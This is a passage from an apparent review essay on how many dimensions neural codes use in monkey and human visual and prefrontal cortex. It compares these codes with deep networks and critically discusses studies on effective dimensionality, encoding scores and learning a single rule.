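The same kind of spectrum appeared in each of V1, V2, V3 and V4, which are successive stages of visual processing. The slope became slightly shallower from V1 to V4, so the later areas spread their variance a little more evenly across dimensions. Other studies report conflicting trends. Chun and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which dimensionality tended to fall across successive stages of both visual cortex and convolutional networks. Ghosh and colleagues instead found that effective rank rose along the human hierarchy, although the spectra of some higher areas did not fit a power law well.

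### A hundred dimensions in the monkey

Before these large datasets existed, a reasonable estimate for the top of the visual hierarchy was about a hundred dimensions. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014) reported it in *Dimensionality of Object Representations in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*. They recorded 674 neurons in two macaques' anterior inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, while the animals viewed 806 photographs of faces, bodies, fruit, tools and other things on a plain grey background.

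The team made two estimates of dimensionality from the full dataset. The first, which uses the same principle as the nearest-neighbour methods for intrinsic dimension, gave 40. The second counted the components whose eigenvalues exceeded those of shuffled data. It gave 52 components, which together explained 59 per cent of the variance.

Lehky and colleagues saw that the second count rose as they added neurons or photographs, so they fitted curves that level off and read the final value from each. Two types of curve, each fitted in two orders, gave 80, 87, 97 and 105, with a mean of 93 and a standard deviation of 11. The standard deviation reflects only the differences between the four fits, not the larger uncertainty about whether the count levels off at all. Lehky and colleagues say their data were too few and too noisy to tell whether it does.

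The count includes every component that stands out from the noise, and more data lower the noise, so the count grows with the amount of data. How fast it grows depends on how the variances fall off from one component to the next. If each component has half the variance of the one before, halving the noise level adds just one component to the count. If the variances follow a power law with α = 1, each halving doubles the count. A study of this size might therefore find about 100 dimensions even if there were no limit.

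Lehky and colleagues had a biological reason to expect a limit on the number of dimensions. The retina has a finite number of noisy receptors, and they argued that later areas can rearrange the dimensions they receive but can't create new ones. This is true of intrinsic dimension, with the usual assumptions about smooth maps. But their final estimate counted linear components, and an area can add those, as the unit for the product of colour and shape did in the example of circles and triangles.

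They also estimated about 500 dimensions for the photographs themselves and inferred that the brain reduces dimensionality on the way to inferotemporal cortex. Noise may explain some of that gap, because it hides weak components in neural responses but not in pixels. Gauthaman and colleagues report a power-law pattern in more recent monkey recordings, consistent with their human results. The estimate of 93 is therefore probably a lower bound on the number of linear dimensions.

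### Are many tasks the cause?

None of these studies varied the number of tasks an animal or person had to perform, so they can't show that having many tasks causes the high number of dimensions. But they can show that the current task doesn't determine that number. The macaques only had to keep their eyes on a small spot, and the photographs were irrelevant to that. The people in the scanner only had to say whether they had seen each photograph before, yet their visual cortex responded along thousands of dimensions.

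Many different tasks, over a lifetime or over evolution, could still have produced such a code, but one of Gauthaman and colleagues' control tests gives some reason to doubt that explanation. They ran the same analysis on a frontal region that responds only weakly to images. The signal there was about ten times weaker, yet it declined with a similar slope. If the demands of vision determined the slope, a similar one would be unexpected in a region that does so little visual processing. A general property of how cortex wires itself would explain the similarity more easily. One possibility they mention is Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. It needs no goal or feedback about success, and under certain conditions it may lead to power-law spectra.

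The best-developed rival explanation is efficient coding, the theory that neurons convey as much information about natural inputs as biological limits allow. Natural scenes vary in an enormous number of ways, so a system that preserves this variation will have many dimensions even if it never performs a task. For example, a neural network that Ghosh and colleagues trained without labels developed a clear power law, and training it on a single labelled task then disrupted the fit.

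Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested how far this principle can go by building an 11-layer network that learns without labels, a task or an error signal passed back from the output. Each layer first applies nine fixed filters, eight for edges at different orientations and one for coarse structure. It then runs principal component analysis on the results across a set of natural images and passes the strongest components to the next layer. The early layers came to respond to edges and colours, and the later ones to textures, shapes and objects.

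People could recognise what the final layer had learned. Participants saw a group of images that activated one unit either strongly or least, then chose which of two other groups matched it. They were right 87 per cent of the time for a network that had learned from 10,000 images, 68 per cent for an untrained network, and 96 per cent for a conventional network trained on a million labelled images. Applying principal component analysis only to the last layer gave 60 per cent, so the result depended on repeating the analysis from layer to layer.

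The features also predicted fMRI responses in higher visual cortex. After learning from 1,000 images, the network predicted them much better than the same architecture without training. Then training it to classify ImageNet photographs further improved the predictions from the sixth layer onwards. This combination did better than training on labels alone with 1,000 images, and about equally well with 10,000.

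Passi and colleagues consider training with labels necessary for strong predictions of brain activity, and suggest that it works together with efficient coding. But the labelled stage was a single task, even though it had a thousand categories, so features that resemble those of visual cortex can emerge from learning without a task followed by training on just one.

How well a network predicts brain responses is evidence about which features the cortex has, and only indirectly about how many. Representational similarity analysis has the same weakness. According to Gauthaman and colleagues, such scores depend mostly on the first ten or so components and hardly at all on the rest, so a network could predict cortex well with none of the long tail of weak dimensions.

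Passi and colleagues' learning rule would even tend to remove that tail, because each layer keeps only the strongest components. They justify this with a version of efficient coding in which higher areas devote their resources to the features that vary most. Another version, usually applied to the retina and V1, equalises the variance of all components, which would give an α of 0. Measured spectra fall between these extremes. Efficient coding is compatible with a high-dimensional cortex, but the spectrum it predicts depends on what one assumes about the noise and the limits on the neurons.

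The two explanations may partly overlap. If an animal can't know which features its future tasks will need, evolution could have favoured preserving most of the variation in natural images. But the explanations differ on what should change a representation during an animal's life. Passi and colleagues predict that exposure to images with unfamiliar statistics will shift visual representations towards the features that vary most, perhaps within minutes or hours and without any task or reward. If tasks shape the representations instead, new demands on the same images should change them more than exposure alone, which should have little effect.

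## Are networks with more dimensions better models of visual cortex?

Encoding scores offer a less direct way to study the dimensionality of visual cortex. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network, then fit a linear map from the network's features to each neuron's responses. The encoding score is the share of variance in the responses to new images that this map predicts, usually adjusted for noise. Suppose the predictions correlate at 0.6 with a neuron's responses, and noise would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.8. The score is then (0.6/0.8)², or 56 per cent. If cortex represents images along many dimensions, networks with few dimensions should score poorly.

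### Comparing 568 layers

Elmoznino and Bonner tested this with 568 convolutional layers from 46 networks, most of them ResNets. Some had learned to classify objects, some had learned without labels, and some were untrained. For each layer, the researchers averaged each feature over all positions, then computed the effective dimensionality of the layer's responses to 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They also measured how well the layer predicted activity at 168 recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images, each showing one of 64 objects pasted onto a natural scene.

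Layers with higher effective dimensionality had higher encoding scores. This strong correlation held separately for networks trained with labels, networks trained without them, and untrained networks. It also held when Elmoznino and Bonner compared the same layer across networks, so neither depth nor the number of units can explain it. The spectra of the best layers approached a power law with α = 1, the exponent that Stringer and colleagues had reported for mouse V1.

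In four people who viewed pictures of 810 objects during fMRI, layers with more dimensions also better predicted responses in the lateral occipital region, which supports object recognition. The relationship was weaker in most other visual areas of both species, and absent in monkey V1. Elmoznino and Bonner suggest that V1 was an exception because its recordings used simple textures, which may not require many features, and because V1 mainly detects edges, which even a network with few dimensions can do.

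The study also found that trained networks had more dimensions than untrained ones. This contradicts the simplest version of the single-task hypothesis, because learning one task apparently added dimensions to the convolutional layers. The finding is compatible with neural collapse, because collapse occurs mainly in the last layers before the output and the study left out fully connected layers. Networks trained on varied photographs also had more dimensions than networks trained only on indoor scenes, but that difference concerns the range of images rather than the number of tasks.

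### Why more dimensions could improve prediction

A network with more dimensions can predict visual cortex better even if the cortex has few dimensions. Suppose natural images vary along 1,000 equally strong directions, and a network represents 100 of them, chosen at random. With unlimited data and no noise, a linear map from the network explains on average a tenth of the variance of any neuron that responds to these images. With 500 random directions, it explains half. These averages are the same whether the cortex uses 10 of the directions or 900.

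A network can also do well by representing the right directions. If the cortex uses only ten directions, a network with exactly those ten explains everything. Elmoznino and Bonner simulated the effects of both dimensionality and how well a network's directions match the brain's. Dimensionality and encoding scores were unrelated when the networks differed mainly in how well their directions matched. When the networks differed greatly in dimensionality and all matched the brain at least partly, those with more dimensions scored higher. Scores could also peak at a low or intermediate dimensionality if networks with that many dimensions matched the brain best. The results for inferotemporal cortex fit the case in which networks with more dimensions score higher.

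Elmoznino and Bonner acknowledge that their method can't measure the dimensionality of the cortex. As a more direct test, they propose using a high-dimensional network to design images that vary in as many independent ways as possible. If the dimensionality of cortical responses kept rising with that of the images, the cortex would have at least as many dimensions as the images. A levelling off would mean that the cortex's maximum dimensionality is lower than that of the images.

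### New categories and open-ended tasks

Elmoznino and Bonner also tested whether extra dimensions help a network learn new categories. They used the prototype rule of Sorscher and colleagues to classify new images from 50 categories that none of the networks had seen in training, with 50 examples of each category. Layers with higher effective dimensionality were substantially more accurate.

They attribute the benefit to the concentration effect in Sorscher and colleagues' theory of learning from few examples. When a category's images vary in more directions, less of that variation lies along the line between its centre and another category's, so images are less likely to stray towards the wrong category. In an evenly spread cloud of images, a line in a random direction contains on average 1/12 of the variance if the cloud has 12 dimensions, but only 1/35 if it has 35. In networks with higher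 effective dimensionality, images did lie closer to their own category's centre along the lines between centres, relative to the size of the cloud. More examples can't remove this kind of error, which may be why dimensionality still mattered with 50 images per category.

The experiment supports Elmoznino and Bonner's suggestion that high-dimensional codes suit an open-ended set of tasks. Their suggestion that low-dimensional codes suit fixed tasks is more speculative, because the study did not compare networks by how many tasks they had learned. As indirect evidence, they point out that networks that classify objects more accurately also tend to predict brain activity better, but only up to a point. The most accurate classifiers may discard variation within a category that the brain keeps, such as differences in an object's pose.

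Later work gives some support to this explanation. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* compared how networks represent properties of a scene, including pose, viewpoint, lighting and background. Networks whose activity barely changed with an object's pose were noticeably worse at predicting neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex. Networks that kept such properties in directions separate from other information generally made better predictions.

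Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks directly in a study of hearing, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*. They trained networks on sound clips that were each labelled with a spoken word, the speaker and the background sound. Networks that learned all three tasks predicted fMRI responses in human auditory cortex better than networks that learned only one. The clips were the same, so the benefit must come from the extra labels. This effect has not yet been tested in vision.

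### Networks with different designs

The link between dimensionality and encoding scores does not appear in every collection of networks. Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 diverse models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. According to Elmoznino and Bonner, an earlier version of this work found that trained networks had higher effective dimensionality than untrained ones, but found no correlation between it and encoding scores among the trained networks.

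Elmoznino and Bonner give two main reasons for the discrepancy. First, Conwell and colleagues' models included convolutional networks, transformers and other designs with different normalisation steps, and these differences can change the eigenspectrum regardless of what a network has learned. Second, Conwell and colleagues kept positions separate when they computed effective dimensionality, and that version of the measure predicted encoding scores less well in Elmoznino and Bonner's own networks.

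The first reply is reasonable, but it also limits the original result. If effective dimensionality isn't comparable between a ResNet and a transformer, it is hardly comparable between a ResNet and a monkey's cortex. The finding would then apply only to convolutional networks of similar design.

More units do not have the same effect as higher effective dimensionality. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) found no significant correlation between the number of units in a network's best layer and its score for inferotemporal cortex. For V4, an earlier visual area, the correlation was moderate (0.46).

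### The strength and direction of components

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, explain mathematically why dimensionality alone can't determine how well a network predicts the brain. They write the prediction error as a sum over the network's principal components:

error = W₁E₁ + W₂E₂ + W₃E₃ + …

Here Wᵢ is the share of the cortical responses' variance that lies along the network's ith component. Eᵢ is the fraction of that share that the linear map fails to predict, and it depends only on the eigenspectrum and the number of images used for fitting. The weaker a component is, the more images it takes for the map to learn it.

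For example, suppose two networks each have 1,000 components and we fit a map with 500 images. In the first network, all the components have equal variance, so the effective dimensionality is 1,000. In the second, ten components each have 100 times the variance of each of the others, so the effective dimensionality is 39. The table gives the errors from the formula without noise.

| Network | Effective dimensionality | Error if the cortical signal lies along ten components (the strongest in the second network) | Error if it lies along the other 990 |
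|---|---|---|---|
| Equal components | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Ten strong components | 39 | 0.02% | 51% |

The second network can therefore predict far better than the first or slightly worse, depending on which directions the cortex uses.

Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 networks. To separate the effects of the eigenspectrum and the alignment (the W terms), they calculated the error for hypothetical networks that combined one network's spectrum with another's alignment. An untrained ResNet-50 had a much steeper spectrum than a trained one, which agrees with Elmoznino and Bonner's finding that training adds dimensions. But swapping the spectra hardly changed how well the networks predicted inferotemporal cortex, while swapping the alignment changed it a lot. In V1, however, swapping the spectra of early and late layers had more effect than swapping their alignment.

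When Canatar and colleagues used the full activity of each layer, they found little relationship between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any of the four visual areas they studied. When they averaged each feature over all positions, as Elmoznino and Bonner had done, a fairly strong relationship appeared in inferotemporal cortex. This averaging made predictions worse overall, so it discards information that helps predict brain activity. However, the relationship also appeared when they averaged only to compute effective dimensionality and took the encoding scores from unaveraged activity.

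The disagreement therefore seems to come more from what researchers count than from mistakes in either analysis. The variety of a network's features predicts its score for inferotemporal cortex, but the spread of its activity over features and positions together predicts that score weakly or not at all.

### What does a high encoding score mean?

A more general criticism is that networks may score well under linear regression because of properties that have little to do with the brain. The opinion piece *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?* argues that by selecting networks for high encoding scores, researchers have mostly rediscovered the biases of regression. It describes a case in which the models that best fitted a neural circuit were inconsistent with the circuit's known properties.

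Elmoznino and Bonner tested on new images, which rules out overfitting but doesn't answer this objection. In the example with 1,000 image directions, the network with 500 also predicts responses to new images better than the one with 100, even when the cortex uses only ten. A better answer is that they found the same relationship with representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems without fitting any weights. But that method is limited because its scores depend mostly on about ten strong components.

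Researchers can test whether a flexible comparison finds the right model by simulating data from a known model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this for human judgments instead of brain recordings. They fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial judgments and refitted all 20 networks to them.

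The network that had generated the judgments should have predicted them best, but it did so less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of judgments. Some networks were systematically ranked as the best predictor more often than they should have been. These errors were partly related to the effective dimensionality of the transformed features. This supports the concern that flexible fitting can favour some representations for reasons other than their similarity to the system under study.

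A network's encoding score depends partly on how it arranges its activity internally, so the score can change even when the network's function does not. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a search through different sets of weights that leave a network's function unchanged. The search moved one vision transformer's score for inferotemporal cortex from 0.618 to 0.719, using recordings from the same 168 sites and 3,200 images as Elmoznino and Bonner. On sites and images not used in the search, the difference was 0.039.

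Other studies raise similar doubts. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined which visual features drive predictions of the same monkey recordings and concluded that accurate predictions are not a good measure of similarity. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, discuss networks that predict neurons well but differ greatly in how well they can generate images that control them. Encoding models remain useful for predicting brain activity, but a high encoding score is weak evidence that a network and a brain use the same code.

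### Fewer local dimensions and better prediction

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yu and colleagues report what appears to be the opposite of Elmoznino and Bonner's result. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of image representations with Levina and Bickel's nearest-neighbour method. Their main analysis used ConvNeXts, a family of modern convolutional networks, and the Natural Scenes Dataset, the human fMRI data that the Ghosh and Gauthaman teams also analysed.

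When dimension was estimated using 100 neighbours per image, networks with lower dimension better predicted responses in the extrastriate body area, which responds strongly to pictures of bodies. They also classified ImageNet photographs more accurately, consistent with Ansuini and colleagues' 2019 results, and their representations were more similar to that of the most accurate network. The correlations were weaker but still significant across 51 networks of four types, including transformers.

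The correlations were strongest for small neighbourhoods and weakened as the neighbourhoods grew, and at the largest sizes some may have changed sign. To check that this wasn't simply an effect of sample size, Yu and colleagues estimated the dimension within the 1,000 nearest neighbours of one randomly chosen image. These estimates still correlated negatively with accuracy and brain prediction. The correlations were weaker for 1,000 images drawn at random from the whole dataset.

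They conclude that local dimension predicts a network's similarity to the brain, while global dimension does not. But their "global" measure is the same nearest-neighbour estimate with larger neighbourhoods. They did not compute effective dimensionality, so their result doesn't contradict Elmoznino and Bonner's.

The evidence for a specifically local effect on brain prediction is also mixed. When Yu and colleagues extended the analysis to other types of network, they chose the neighbourhood size that worked best for each comparison. They used 50 neighbours for accuracy and for similarity between networks, but 1,000 for brain prediction, which is hardly local. Choosing the size after seeing the results probably also made the correlations look stronger. An appendix describes the correlation between dimension and brain prediction as positive in all eight participants, but the main text reports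 a negative one. This is probably a wording error, but it matters because the sign is the main point of the result.

Finally, the study can't show that low local dimension causes better prediction. Larger networks had lower local dimension, with a correlation of −0.76 between dimension and the logarithm of parameter count, as did networks trained on larger datasets. These networks were also more accurate and predicted the brain better, so low local dimension could be a by-product of size and training data.

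### Many directions overall, few within a neighbourhood

A representation can spread over many directions overall and still vary along only a few within each small neighbourhood. The winding curve in the discussion of intrinsic dimension is an extreme example, with an effective dimensionality of 100 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. Clusters of images are a more realistic example.

Suppose two networks each represent 10,000 images, with 100 images in each of 100 categories. In both networks, differences between category centres contribute a variance of 1 and differences within categories contribute 0.1. The first network places the centres at equal distances from one another, which takes 99 directions, and each category varies along five directions of its own. The second places the centres at random in ten directions, and all its categories vary along the same 50 further directions. The table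 compares the two networks, and its nearest-neighbour figures are approximate.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that separate categories | 99 | 10 |
| Directions within a category | 5 | 50 |
| Effective dimensionality | 120 | 12 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate, 20 neighbours | 4 | 20 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate, 1,000 neighbours | 8 | 6 |

The first network has ten times the effective dimensionality of the second but a much lower local dimension. The local estimates are below the true values of 5 and 50 because each category has only 100 images. With 1,000 neighbours, each neighbourhood spans ten categories, and the estimate mostly reflects how far apart the categories are relative to their size. This estimate is nearly the same for both networks and far from the effective dimensionality of either. A global nearest-neighbour estimate is therefore a poor substitute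 for effective dimensionality.

Both studies could be right if good models of the brain resemble the first network. Such models would have high effective dimensionality because they separate many kinds of image, and low local dimension because they represent similar images along only a few directions. Training on many categories would encourage both properties through neural collapse.

The two results are therefore compatible, but nobody has shown that this explains them. Elmoznino and Bonner studied layers at many depths, mostly in ResNets, and included untrained networks, whereas Yu and colleagues compared one representation from each trained network, mostly ConvNeXts. The explanation also does not fit easily with Sorscher and colleagues' theory, in which a new category is easier to learn from few examples when its variation spreads over many directions. A curved cloud could have both high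 effective dimensionality and low local dimension, but neither study checked for this. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to measure both quantities in the same layers and check whether each still predicts the same brain recordings when the other is held constant.

### The dimensions that networks and brains share

Counting a network's dimensions does not show which ones it shares with the brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 principal components from networks that differed in random starting weights, architecture or training task. They measured how well they could predict each component from the activity of other networks and, separately, from human fMRI responses to the same photographs.

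Most components were specific to one network and matched the brain poorly. A small group appeared in nearly all the trained networks and matched the brain well. Very few components matched the brain well but appeared only in networks with a particular architecture or task. Untrained networks also shared components with one another, but those matched the brain much less well, so the statistics of images alone don't explain the result.

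When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared components, its similarity to the brain hardly changed. This suggests that most of a network's extra dimensions contribute little to its measured similarity. It doesn't show that visual cortex uses only ten dimensions, because the measure they used, representational similarity analysis, is insensitive to weak components.

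To compare training tasks, Chen and Bonner used nine ResNet-50 networks, each trained on a different task. One had learned to classify objects, and the others had learned without labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images or by working out how far an image had been rotated. They found much the same brain-like components across these networks. A network apparently doesn't need to learn many tasks to develop the features it shares most strongly with human visual cortex.

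## Does a brain that learns one task also reduce its dimensions?

Comparing single-task networks with brains is a little unfair, because the networks learn their task from scratch, while people and animals have already learned many others. A fairer test is to train an animal on one narrow task that is new to it and record its neurons from the first day.

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two macaques, recording from the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps animals follow rules. Some neuroscientists have held that neurons there adapt to the current task and represent little else, which would give few dimensions. Others have held that they respond to random combinations of everything the animal sees, which would give many dimensions and let a linear readout learn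 almost any rule. Wójcik and colleagues suspected that each view is right at a different stage of learning.

### One rule, learned from scratch

On each trial, a monkey saw a blue or green circle and then a square or a diamond. The monkey got a reward when blue was followed by a square or green by a diamond, but not for the other two combinations. This is an exclusive-or rule, so neither colour nor shape predicts the reward on its own. The square or diamond could also be narrow or wide, but its width never affected the reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen's centre. As they learned the rule, they increasingly looked away early on trials that would bring no reward.

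The team recorded 376 neurons in this experiment and divided the sessions into four stages of learning. They moved the electrodes before every session to find new neurons, then pooled the neurons from both monkeys at each stage. The study therefore compares different neurons early and late in training and can't show how any single neuron changed.

In the first stage, a linear readout could decode colour, shape and the rule (whether the combination would bring a reward). By the last stage, it decoded colour, shape and width less accurately, but its accuracy for the rule had not detectably changed. Shattering dimensionality, averaged over all 35 ways of splitting the eight combinations of colour, shape and width into two equal groups, also fell. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 0.466 to 0.581.

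These figures suggest a partial reduction. The team ignored width in the principal component analysis, which leaves four conditions and at most three dimensions. If the three components account for all the variance, the effective dimensionality was at most about 2.8 in the first stage and 2.4 in the last. A population that represented only the rule would have an effective dimensionality of 1.

Individual neurons' responses followed the same trend. Wójcik and colleagues described each neuron by three numbers: how strongly it responded to colour, to shape and to their combination. Early in training, these numbers were scattered much as if they had been drawn at random. Later, the population moved towards a pattern in which neurons respond only to the combination, which is the only information needed to apply the rule.

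Wójcik and colleagues suggest that a brain drops colour and shape, even though a readout could ignore them, because activity uses energy. They trained small networks on the same rule, giving them the combination of colour and shape as a ready-made input. With a penalty on total activity, the units came to respond only to the combination, whereas without it they kept their random mixture of responses. Weight decay had a similar effect in the regression networks of Andriopoulos and colleagues, which did not collapse without it. Small starting weights or noise might also produce the result, so the recordings don't establish that saving energy is the cause.

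One weakness of the experiment is that the rule was identical to the expected reward, so the surviving signal could reflect anticipation of the reward. To address this, the team reanalysed older recordings from four monkeys that had learned to report whether two shapes matched. This is also an exclusive-or problem, but both answers could earn a reward. The neurons again moved towards representing only the rule.

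Decoding of the rule stayed steady, which makes a general loss of signal unlikely, but familiarity is harder to rule out. The monkeys saw the same few stimuli for weeks, and no comparison group saw them without a rule to learn, so responses to colour and shape might have faded anyway. The evidence for a decline was much stronger for shape (P < 0.001) than for colour (P = 0.029) or width (P = 0.032), and these were one-sided tests.

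### New colours, same rule

In a second experiment, Wójcik and colleagues added two new colours, pink and khaki, one with the same role as blue and the other with the same role as green. The colours now differed in which shape they made rewarding and in whether they belonged to the old pair or the new one, but only the first difference mattered. This experiment also avoids the problem with reward, because the team analysed activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward would follow.

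The number of dimensions fell again over the four stages, as the neurons came to distinguish less between the old and new pairs, while the colour's role remained as easy to decode as before. In the first stage, many neurons mainly distinguished new colours from old ones, which the team interprets as a response to novelty. In the next stage, the responses resembled a random mixture, and they moved towards representing the colour's role only later.

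Neurons also came to represent the two pairs of colours more similarly. At first, their preferences between blue and green did not correlate significantly with their preferences between pink and khaki (correlation −0.15). By the last stage the correlation was 0.37, and a readout trained to identify the role from one pair worked well on the other. Johnston and Fusi's multi-task networks likewise came to represent shared variables in a way that generalised to new stimuli.

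Studying an animal that learns a single rule doesn't show what happens when tasks conflict. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that when an animal has to switch between such tasks, the prefrontal cortex might keep a high-dimensional code to stay flexible and prevent interference.

### Two tasks that conflict

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022), Flesch, Juechems and colleagues studied 32 people who learned two conflicting tasks. The participants saw pictures of trees and decided whether to plant each one. In one context the right answer depended on how leafy the tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. A coloured frame around the picture told them which context applied. Their accuracy rose from 64 per cent before training to 88 per cent in the final session, held in an fMRI scanner.

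Because of this conflict, a simple code cannot solve the task. Suppose one unit encodes whether the tree is leafy, another whether it is branchy, and a third which context applies. A leafy tree with few branches should be planted in the leaf context and rejected in the branch context, and the reverse holds for a branchy tree with few leaves. As with exclusive-or on the flat square, the two cases to plant have the same midpoint as the two cases to reject, so no weighted sum of the three units can separate the two pairs.

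A network can get around this problem in two ways. It can add dimensions by representing random combinations of the three variables, which makes nearly any grouping separable. Alternatively, it can suppress leafiness in the branch context and branchiness in the leaf context, so a readout only has to add the two features.

The table compares these solutions with a code for a single rule. Each has eight conditions, such as the combinations of leafiness, branchiness and context, and no noise. The last column shows the best average accuracy of a linear readout over all 35 ways to split the conditions into two equal groups.

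| What the code represents | Distinct points | Dimensions | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight conditions, in random positions | 8 | 7 | 100% |
| Two conflicting tasks, with the irrelevant feature suppressed | 4 | 3 | 71% |
| One yes-or-no rule | 2 | 1 | 63% |

Shattering dimensionality stays well above 50 per cent even when a representation encodes only the single rule. One of the 35 splits is the rule itself. Another 16 differ from it by swapping one condition from each group, so a readout of the rule classifies those with 75 per cent accuracy. The other 18 are at chance. A modest fall in this measure can therefore reflect a large loss of dimensions.

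In simulations with a simpler version of the tasks, Flesch and colleagues found that networks with small starting weights (rich learning) learned to suppress the irrelevant feature, while those with large ones (lazy learning) kept a random expansion of their inputs. Six principal components covered 95 per cent of the variance in the rich networks, compared with nine in the lazy ones. The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster but were less robust. They needed eight of their nine components to perform at their best, while the rich networks needed only three of their six. The rich networks also tolerated more noise in their inputs.

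Activity in three regions of the participants' brains resembled activity in the rich networks: the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the middle cingulate cortex and the posterior parietal cortex. It varied mainly with the feature relevant to each task, along perpendicular directions for the two tasks. Flesch and colleagues also reanalysed prefrontal recordings from two monkeys that had performed a similar pair of tasks. The recordings from one monkey strongly supported the same arrangement, but the other monkey's neurons mostly followed a single feature.

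Conflicting tasks therefore don't always require a code that keeps all the information. Representing the tasks at right angles to each other prevents much of the interference and requires only a few extra dimensions. However, the participants entered the scanner only after training, so the experiment can't show whether their brains had used more dimensions at the start. The main comparison also used representational similarity analysis, which is barely sensitive to weak dimensions.

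### Visual and frontal cortex

In the early visual cortex of the same participants, a decoder trained on a feature when it was relevant to the task still worked when the feature was irrelevant. In the three frontal and parietal regions, this transfer was too weak to pass the study's threshold. The early visual cortex apparently still represented the leaves when people were ignoring them, much as the early layers of a single-task network keep features that later layers discard.

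Brincat and colleagues (2018), in *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, had found a similar progression in monkeys that categorised visual stimuli. Activity in the visual areas mostly reflected features of the stimulus, such as colour or direction of movement, while activity in the prefrontal cortex mostly reflected the categories that mattered for the task. The dimensionality of the activity fell steadily from the visual areas through intermediate areas to the frontal cortex.

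The change between areas is gradual. According to the Picower Institute's *From seeing to judging*, category information was strongest in the prefrontal cortex but often substantial in three other areas, including a visual area in the temporal lobe. An earlier study from the same group had found high-dimensional activity in the prefrontal cortex. The two results are compatible if prefrontal neurons use as many dimensions as the current goal requires, as Medical Xpress' *As brain extracts meaning from vision, study tracks progression of processing* (2018) suggests.

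*Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception*, a human fMRI study, reports the opposite trend. Dimensionality was relatively low in early visual areas and substantially higher in frontal and parietal networks. The study measured dimensionality as the number of dimensions needed to reproduce most of the pattern of differences between responses to 33 images. Random differences take many dimensions to reproduce, so a noisier signal from the frontal regions could produce the same trend. Participants also had to recognise what the pictures showed, which requires more distinctions than sorting stimuli into two categories.

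### Mixed selectivity and mistakes

The argument that the prefrontal cortex is high-dimensional relies largely on an experiment reported in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti and colleagues, 2013). Two monkeys memorised a sequence of two different objects, drawn from a set of four. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise the sequence when it reappeared, and in others to recall it by looking at the two objects in the right order. The twelve possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

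Many of the 237 prefrontal neurons had mixed selectivity, like the unit in the earlier example that responded to the product of colour and shape. One neuron responded most to a particular object when it came first in the sequence, and even more strongly if the task was recognition. Such responses add dimensions when they are nonlinear, meaning they are not just the sum of separate effects.

Nonlinear responses can add many dimensions. If every neuron only added up separate effects, the population would have at most three dimensions for the first object, three for the second and one for the task, or seven in all. Rigotti and colleagues estimated 24, the maximum their method allows for 24 conditions. (24 points span at most 23 dimensions, but the method counts one more.) To reach that figure, they had to add artificial neurons, which they made by relabelling the objects in real recordings.

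When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimensionality fell. The team ruled out several simpler explanations, such as lower firing rates and more variable responses. The result suggests that the monkeys were using the extra dimensions, although a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the drop in dimensionality.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a related result in mice that had to combine two visual cues to decide which way to turn. When a mouse chose wrongly, each neuron in its retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less information about the correct combination. This combination was an exclusive-or, and the mice could not do the task without it. The result fits well with the findings of Wójcik and colleagues, whose monkeys kept the exclusive-or signal while losing the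 colour and shape signals. Animals may make mistakes when the brain loses a combination that the task needs, even if it could do without many other dimensions.

In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found more neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex of macaques than in their parietal cortex during a memory task. So Wójcik and colleagues saw dimensionality fall in an area that seems well suited to producing high-dimensional representations.

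### Abstract but still separable

A rule can carry over to new situations even when the representation is not low-dimensional. Bernardi and colleagues trained monkeys to respond to four images under two sets of rules, which switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After a switch, the monkeys made a mistake on the first image but did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they must have inferred that the rules for all the images had changed.

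In the hippocampus and two frontal areas, a readout trained to identify the current rules in some conditions worked in conditions it had not been trained on. The same activity also let readouts separate the eight conditions into many arbitrary groupings. This code resembles the earlier square with a weak third unit, which is flat enough that a colour readout trained on circles works on triangles, but bent enough that a readout can compute exclusive-or.

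These monkeys had good reason to keep more dimensions than the monkeys in Wójcik and colleagues' exclusive-or experiment. The same image could require different actions under different rules, so the image alone was never enough to determine the correct action. In the exclusive-or experiment, width was irrelevant on every trial for weeks.

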